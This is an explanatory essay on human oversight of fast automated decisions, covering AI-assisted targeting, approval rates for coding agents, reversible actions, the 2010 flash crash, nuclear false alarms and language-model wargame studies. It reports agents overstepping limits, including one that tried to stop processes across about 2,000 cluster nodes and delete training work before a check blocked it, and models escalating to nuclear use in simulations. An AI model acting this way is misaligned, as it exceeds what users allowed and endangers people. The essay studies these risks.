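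The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Americans relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. According to Newser's summary of New York Times reporting, officials said people still approved every target. But current and former officials warned that analysts might not be able to keep their information up to date at that pace.

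A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at the same time, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone looked at a target. If each target needed half an hour of checking, a thousand would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large military could manage. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that a unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the people Maven replaces might have noticed mistakes.

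On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an American inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government had not officially accepted responsibility by September.

Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis:

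- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that sources blamed people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but a reviewer with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting software had carried warnings to recheck old intelligence. Senior officers ignored them for "expediency".
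- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. A machine may have proposed the school as a target, and a person may have approved it using old information. Longer deliberation wouldn't have helped unless somebody had also compared new pictures with old ones. AI's role remains unsettled because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that commanders had put off ordering one of the usual stages of review for months.

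According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and increased its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program would help if it used different or newer data, but it would probably repeat the mistake if it read the same outdated file. Human analysts may also be able to contribute more with a lighter workload. Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for people, though newer versions of Maven may be better.

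### How often do people approve what software agents ask?

Better figures exist for software agents, because the companies that sell them can log every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command.

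Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, but after 50 or more requests the figure was about 5%. Since ordinary users refuse about 3% of everything, the gap between bad proposals and typical ones shrank from about 14 percentage points to two. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so this comparison is rough.)

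A second AI that automatically reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands. The human testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic had a commercial reason to like this result, and testers working on somebody else's project may be less careful than programmers protecting their own. In an earlier trial, the AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

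Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run without asking for approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

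People could avoid all these requests by writing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The first group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, an AI let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

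| Who decided | Requests per person | Approved an unrequested action when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI first, then the user | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules failed mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which only put off the decision until a request came, and participants then usually approved it. Getting fewer requests didn't make them more careful. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the group with rules.

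The people who had to approve or refuse each action refused 60% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of the requested ones. Their approval was a real check, but they had only 18 decisions to make and no time limit.

People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step.

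### Should a person approve every lethal decision?

Supporters of human approval for killing argue that a person can recognise things nobody thought to put in a program, and can refuse an unlawful order. A named person can also be punished. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force," Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023. Approval also limits how fast an error can spread, because a faulty program can propose a thousand wrong targets, but a person must approve each one.

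A reviewer who can't check anything can be blamed for a decision they didn't make. The Cipher Brief's essay argues that responsibility then shifts towards the developers, testers and commanders who determined what the system could do. Supporters of human approval therefore also have to accept a slower pace of attack, so that reviewers have time to check. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

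Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks the approval comes too late. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van. If they attack every white van they will kill civilians, but if they attack none they may miss a bomb. He argues that commanders should set a policy beforehand on how to balance these risks instead of leaving it to a frightened operator. He wants people on the spot to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong rather than second-guess single decisions.

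One objection is that no rule can foresee every situation. Santoro replies that a hurried person would probably do no better in a situation too new for the machine. That may be true of choosing whom to attack, but a person who notices that a case is strange can also decide not to attack, and a machine may not notice. Santoro also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does, which is often true in an air-defence van but less often for a planned air strike, where somebody could order a new photograph. Rules written beforehand can also be wrong, as Patriot's were, and people are bad at watching for such failures.

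Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College are more pessimistic. Their paper, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, is named after a television comedy in which two workers hide the chocolates they can't wrap fast enough. Hill and Gerras predict that when machines produce decisions faster than people can make them, officers will approve proposals in bundles, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. All three responses clear the backlog but leave only an "illusion of human control". They conclude, without pleasure, they say, that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

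The behaviour Hill and Gerras describe is real. Programmers have already let agents run without asking, to avoid approval requests, and Cigna's doctors signed off on cases in batches. But Hill and Gerras also assume that nobody can slow the flow of requests. That is true for an incoming missile, and Santoro is right that people control such a response mainly by writing the rules. In a bombing campaign, the attacker largely sets the pace and can slow it, though some targets will escape. The Cipher Brief's essay offers a choice that fits both cases, either to slow or narrow the system until a person can really review its proposals, or to admit that it acts by itself and design the safeguards accordingly.

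### Can machines have the reversible decisions?

A popular compromise in cyber defence, similar to Ghanem's, lets software take actions that people can undo and requires human approval for the rest. The speed of attacks puts strong pressure on companies to adopt a rule like this. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that takes a week to approve each repair will often be too late.

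An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier situation soon enough, without too much expense or effort, and if nothing permanent has happened in the meantime. Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances.

| Action | How to undo it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | Let the block expire | A hospital was using the address |
| Disconnect a computer | Reconnect it | It was controlling a pump |
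| Discard changes to a program | Restore the saved version | Nobody had saved the latest work |
| Stop a running job | Start it again | Weeks of results are gone |
| Send a file to an outsider | Ask for it back | The outsider has copied it |

The same command may be safe in one case and dangerous in another, so a list of permitted commands can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones by itself. Anthropic's automatic check tests for unsaved work before it lets an agent discard changes, and tests whether the destination is public before it lets an agent upload code.

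Scale also matters. Stopping one process is usually trivial, but one of Anthropic's agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and delete hundreds of machines' worth of unfinished training work before a check blocked it. A rule that judged each stop separately might have let all of them through, so a cap on actions per hour would help.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, so somebody has to look at the whole sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. An agent might copy customer records into a working folder, which is easy to undo, and later share the folder with a contractor, which might be routine if the records weren't in it.

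An attacker who knows the rule can also exploit it. If the software automatically blocks any address that seems to be attacking, an attacker can fake attacks that appear to come from the company's largest customers, and the software will block those customers. Every block is reversible, but the company loses a day's business.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests but brings back the problem of rubber-stamping. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings if they couldn't. That is sensible, but Yan's participants approved more of the unrequested actions even though they saw fewer approval requests, so reducing interruptions won't be enough. The person also needs to see what the action would do and have time to find out whether it is justified.

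The proposal's largest gap is that it treats waiting as safe. If an intruder is copying medical records and it takes an hour to find someone to approve a shutdown, the copying done in that hour can't be undone, just as the shutdown might be irreversible. When the only effective response is permanent and there is no time to ask, the company has to decide beforehand whether the software may act without approval or must let the copying continue.

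## What happens when both sides act fast, and can more time be bought?

A company being hacked can decide by itself how much authority to give its software. A navy or a government must also consider how much authority its opponent has given to machines, and whether its own people would be too slow to respond.

### Does speed make delegation inevitable?

In March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would let machines decide only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber operations. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete (quoted in Altmann and Sauer 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). If a force that decides in seconds beats one that needs minutes, once one side delegates, the other has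 to follow, even if both would rather have kept people in charge.

Militaries do face this pressure. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for software agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how Russia and Ukraine each felt compelled to match the other's drones, despite years of international talks about such weapons. But it concedes that the war didn't test whether an agreement would have held, since the two sides had none. Most of those drones had human pilots, so their spread is weak evidence about delegation to machines.

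The argument works best when each move responds to the last one, as in a dogfight between aircraft or a contest over radio frequencies. A pilot who takes two seconds to react will lose to a machine that takes a tenth of a second. The argument works less well for a missile fired from another continent, which takes about 30 minutes to arrive whether a general spent a week deciding to fire it or a computer decided in a second. The enemy's faster decision doesn't leave the defender less time to respond, unless the defender was hoping to strike first.

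What the defender stands to lose by waiting also matters. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that governments will take fewer risks with automation if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. For example, the United States chose to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber, whereas Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon. North Korea and Pakistan, whose forces are more vulnerable, might find automation more tempting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet, so these are predictions. Still, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some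 form to keep people in control of nuclear use. Such promises would be hard to explain if delegation were inevitable everywhere, though states could easily break them.

### Two sensible orders that start a battle

Suppose two rival warships, North and South, are patrolling 30 kilometres apart. To guide a missile, a ship first locks its radar onto the target, and the target's receivers can detect the lock. Each captain has ordered the ship's computer to lock on and fire if the other ship locks on. Each order is reasonable by itself, because a lock is a strong sign of an attack and waiting for the missile would leave less time to respond.

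One evening a fault in North's receiver produces a false warning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | North's receiver reports a lock, although South has done nothing |
| 1 second | North's computer locks onto South |
| 2 seconds | South's receiver correctly reports a lock |
| 3 seconds | Both ships have fired |
| About 100 seconds | The missiles arrive, if they fly at 300 metres a second |

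South's equipment worked perfectly. North's crew now see missiles coming, which seems to confirm the false warning, and both captains can honestly report that the other ship locked on first. Each captain had assumed that a lock meant somebody on the other ship had decided to attack. That stopped being true once computers on both ships were allowed to lock on in response to a warning.

The risk grows with the number of ships. If a receiver gives one false warning in 1,000 days, a single pair of ships has about a 1 in 500 chance of a battle on any day. If twenty pairs patrol for 90 days, they can expect 3.6 false warnings, and the chance of having none is less than 3%.

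A short delay would help. If North's computer waited ten seconds to see whether the lock persisted, a two-second fault would pass harmlessly. North has time for this at 30 kilometres, but at six kilometres the missile would arrive in 20 seconds and the delay would use up half of them. If only North adopted the delay, the risk of an accidental battle would halve, because North would no longer act on its own brief faults. South would have to adopt it too to remove the remaining risk.

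Altmann and Sauer describe a similar danger with swarms of drones, whose software might mistake sunlight for a rocket's flame. Each side can test its own swarm, but not against the other's software before a crisis. Altmann and Sauer compare this to what happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27% above the first's. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

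### The crash of 6 May 2010

A more serious example occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Prices were already falling when a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the seller's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

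| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, buy many of the contracts |
| 2:41 | These traders start selling too, and pass contracts rapidly among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | After a drop of 12.75 points, just over 1%, in about half a second, the exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices begin to recover |
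| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

The traders' computers and the seller's program reacted to each other. The computers raised the volume by trading with one another, and the program responded by selling more. In four and a half minutes, the futures fell about 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell 6%. At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was about 9% below the previous day's close. White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, puts the temporary loss at roughly a trillion dollars.

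CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with letting buyers return. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling as the market rose, so the recovery wasn't caused by the program stopping. Prices might still have recovered without the pause. The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and a few traded for a penny, though the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

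In June 2010 regulators approved a longer pause for individual shares. Trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

### Minutes of nuclear warning

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The policy is attractive because missiles in fixed silos might not survive the attack. The American Minuteman missile, which the air force designed in the late 1950s, could launch within minutes of an order (National Security Archive, 2019).

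Warning time depends on the sensor and on where the enemy fires from. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites later gave 25 to 30. But a missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes. Officers need some of that time to assess the warning, reach the president and pass on an order.

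Several false alarms have shown what people can do with those minutes.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | How people caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Software simulating an attack got into NORAD's live display | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then 200 | A computer fault, blamed on a 46-cent chip, put 2s into messages that should have read "000" | The warning sensors showed nothing unusual |
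| 6 June 1980 | Almost the same as three days earlier | The same fault | The sensors again showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | A Soviet satellite mistook reflected sunlight for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction |

In 1979, officials took six minutes to decide against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. That leaves time to spare if satellites give 25 minutes' warning, but it would use up most or all of the time before a missile from a nearby submarine arrived.

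In the three American cases, officers compared the alarm with sensors that the fault hadn't affected. Thinking longer about the same screen might not have helped. Petrov had less evidence. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he later said he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. A program would have sounded the alarm again unless somebody had programmed it to treat a five-missile attack as implausible.

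The United States had begun to respond before it knew the alarms were false. In 1979 ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see such preparations and raise their own alert, which would alarm the Americans further. An unnamed defense official could only hope that the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

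Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Jimmy Carter that more false alarms were likely but that "human safeguards" would stop them from causing a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, pointing out that officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that day or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also notes that relations were calm enough in 1979 for officers to be sceptical from the start. Relations were much worse in 1983, which makes Petrov's decision more impressive but gives little reason to rely on another officer to do the same.

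### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with nuclear crises, so some have asked language models to play the leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player who made the original choice knew it was an accident.

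At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. When a player threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline but in all of those with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned GPT-5.2's lesser escalation into all-out war.

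Jensen and colleagues got much less alarming results with a different test. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models used nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. Models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

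The gap between 95% and 2% probably comes more from differences between the tests than between the models. Payne counted whole games, in which either side could use nuclear weapons on any turn and one side had to win. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions, with nothing to win.

Small changes in a model's instructions or settings matter too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they didn't measure whether the imaginary countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have done very well. Language may also matter.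 Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

These experiments are useful for learning how a model behaves before an officer asks it for advice, but they are poor evidence of how a real crisis would end. The models faced no consequences, and no ministers or generals argued with them. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. The experiments are even weaker evidence about the effects of haste. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. They were also tied to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when it was about to lose for good, which is a reason to worry about crises where one side is running out of time to avoid defeat. It doesn't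 show what happens when a decision must be made in seconds.

### Ways of buying time

A government whose missile submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether the warheads land before it decides how to respond. Such submarines are expensive, and in 2015 Britain budgeted £31 billion for four new ones, plus a £10 billion reserve.

The evidence that submarines make governments more patient is mixed. Britain relies on them entirely and keeps letters in the submarines' safes instead of a plan to launch within minutes. The United States has had missile submarines since 1960, yet it adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s because it also wanted to save its land-based missiles. A government gets the full benefit of submarines only if it accepts that it might lose its land-based missiles, or doesn't build any. Even a hidden submarine can't protect a city from a missile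 already on its way, and better sensors could make submarines easier to find. Horowitz doubts that submarines will become easier to find soon, because small underwater drones have limited power and radio works badly under water.

Communications that survive an attack also give a president more time, because orders that can still be sent tomorrow don't have to be given now. In 2024 the US Air Force signed a contract worth up to $13 billion to replace its airborne command posts. During the 1979 alarm, one of these aircraft took off quickly, but it was of limited use without the president on board. Reliable communications also don't help when the decision itself takes too long, as it can even for a captain standing beside the radar screen.

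Detecting an attack earlier gives people more time to decide, which is useful only if they spend it checking the warning. Satellites have already lengthened nuclear warning times, and Horowitz thinks that AI might recognise a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train the AI on simulated ones, and it might make mistakes in situations that nobody had simulated.

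Hotlines cost very little. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1976 agreed on special messages for nuclear incidents, which the National Security Archive has published. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the scene were only going to help. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. But a hotline works only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline would also have been too slow for North and South, which would have fired long before either captain picked up a telephone.

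Keeping forces apart would help those ships more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other and required them to stay well clear of each other, but set no fixed distance. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s, though better relations in the early 1970s may have contributed. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, starting with sharing information about where and how they operate.

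By keeping their distance, both sides give up a close view of each other, and perhaps a claim to disputed waters. The same distance also gives less time to respond to faster weapons, and ships in a narrow strait can't stay 30 kilometres apart. Altmann and Sauer doubt that governments with advanced swarms would agree to keep them apart, because the governments would lose too much military capability. They prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but a ban would be hard to verify, since a software change could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

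Stock exchanges can buy time most easily, because they can stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards. Two countries at war have no equivalent body to stop them both, and a missile strike can't be undone. Even in markets, a pause can do harm. People who need to sell can't, and others may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts, then suspended them after four days in which they had closed the market early twice. A pause also works better against a computer error than against bad news. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, official advisers thought a five-second pause had been enough in 2010 but might be too short if a major event were driving prices down.

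### When waiting loses the war

Supporters of fast decisions reply that delay can be just as dangerous. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within about three hours, which largely decided the war. An Egyptian commander who spent those hours confirming the reports would have had few aircraft left to respond with.

After the 1967 war, Egypt built hundreds of concrete shelters to protect its aircraft rather than trying to react faster, and in 1973 Israel destroyed few Egyptian aircraft on the ground. The shelters protected aircraft from a first strike roughly as the ocean protects submarines. But they take years and a good deal of money to build, and a commander who is attacked before they are ready has to use the forces already available.

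White accepts that some decisions will be too fast for people, and proposes that commanders design restraints on the system before the fighting begins. They would set how confident it must be before it acts, requiring near certainty in a tense standoff, when a mistake could start a war, and less in a fast defensive battle. Below that level, the system would stand by or take a defensive measure that didn't involve firing. Teams would try to fool the system before an enemy could, and staff would sometimes have to work out by hand how it had reached a plan.

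One advantage of this proposal is that a commander can adopt much of it without the enemy's agreement, as North could adopt its ten-second delay. Its weak point is relying on the confidence a program reports. A program that reports 99% confidence may be right much less often in conditions its designers didn't foresee, and the faulty receiver on North might have reported a lock with complete certainty. In that case, requiring near certainty would not have helped, but a second receiver might have.

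Restraint by default can also help an attacker. An enemy that learns the system stands by when signals are confusing can send such signals just before a real attack. Commanders would therefore have to keep some thresholds secret, although the other side would be less likely to misread their ships if it knew what would make them fire.
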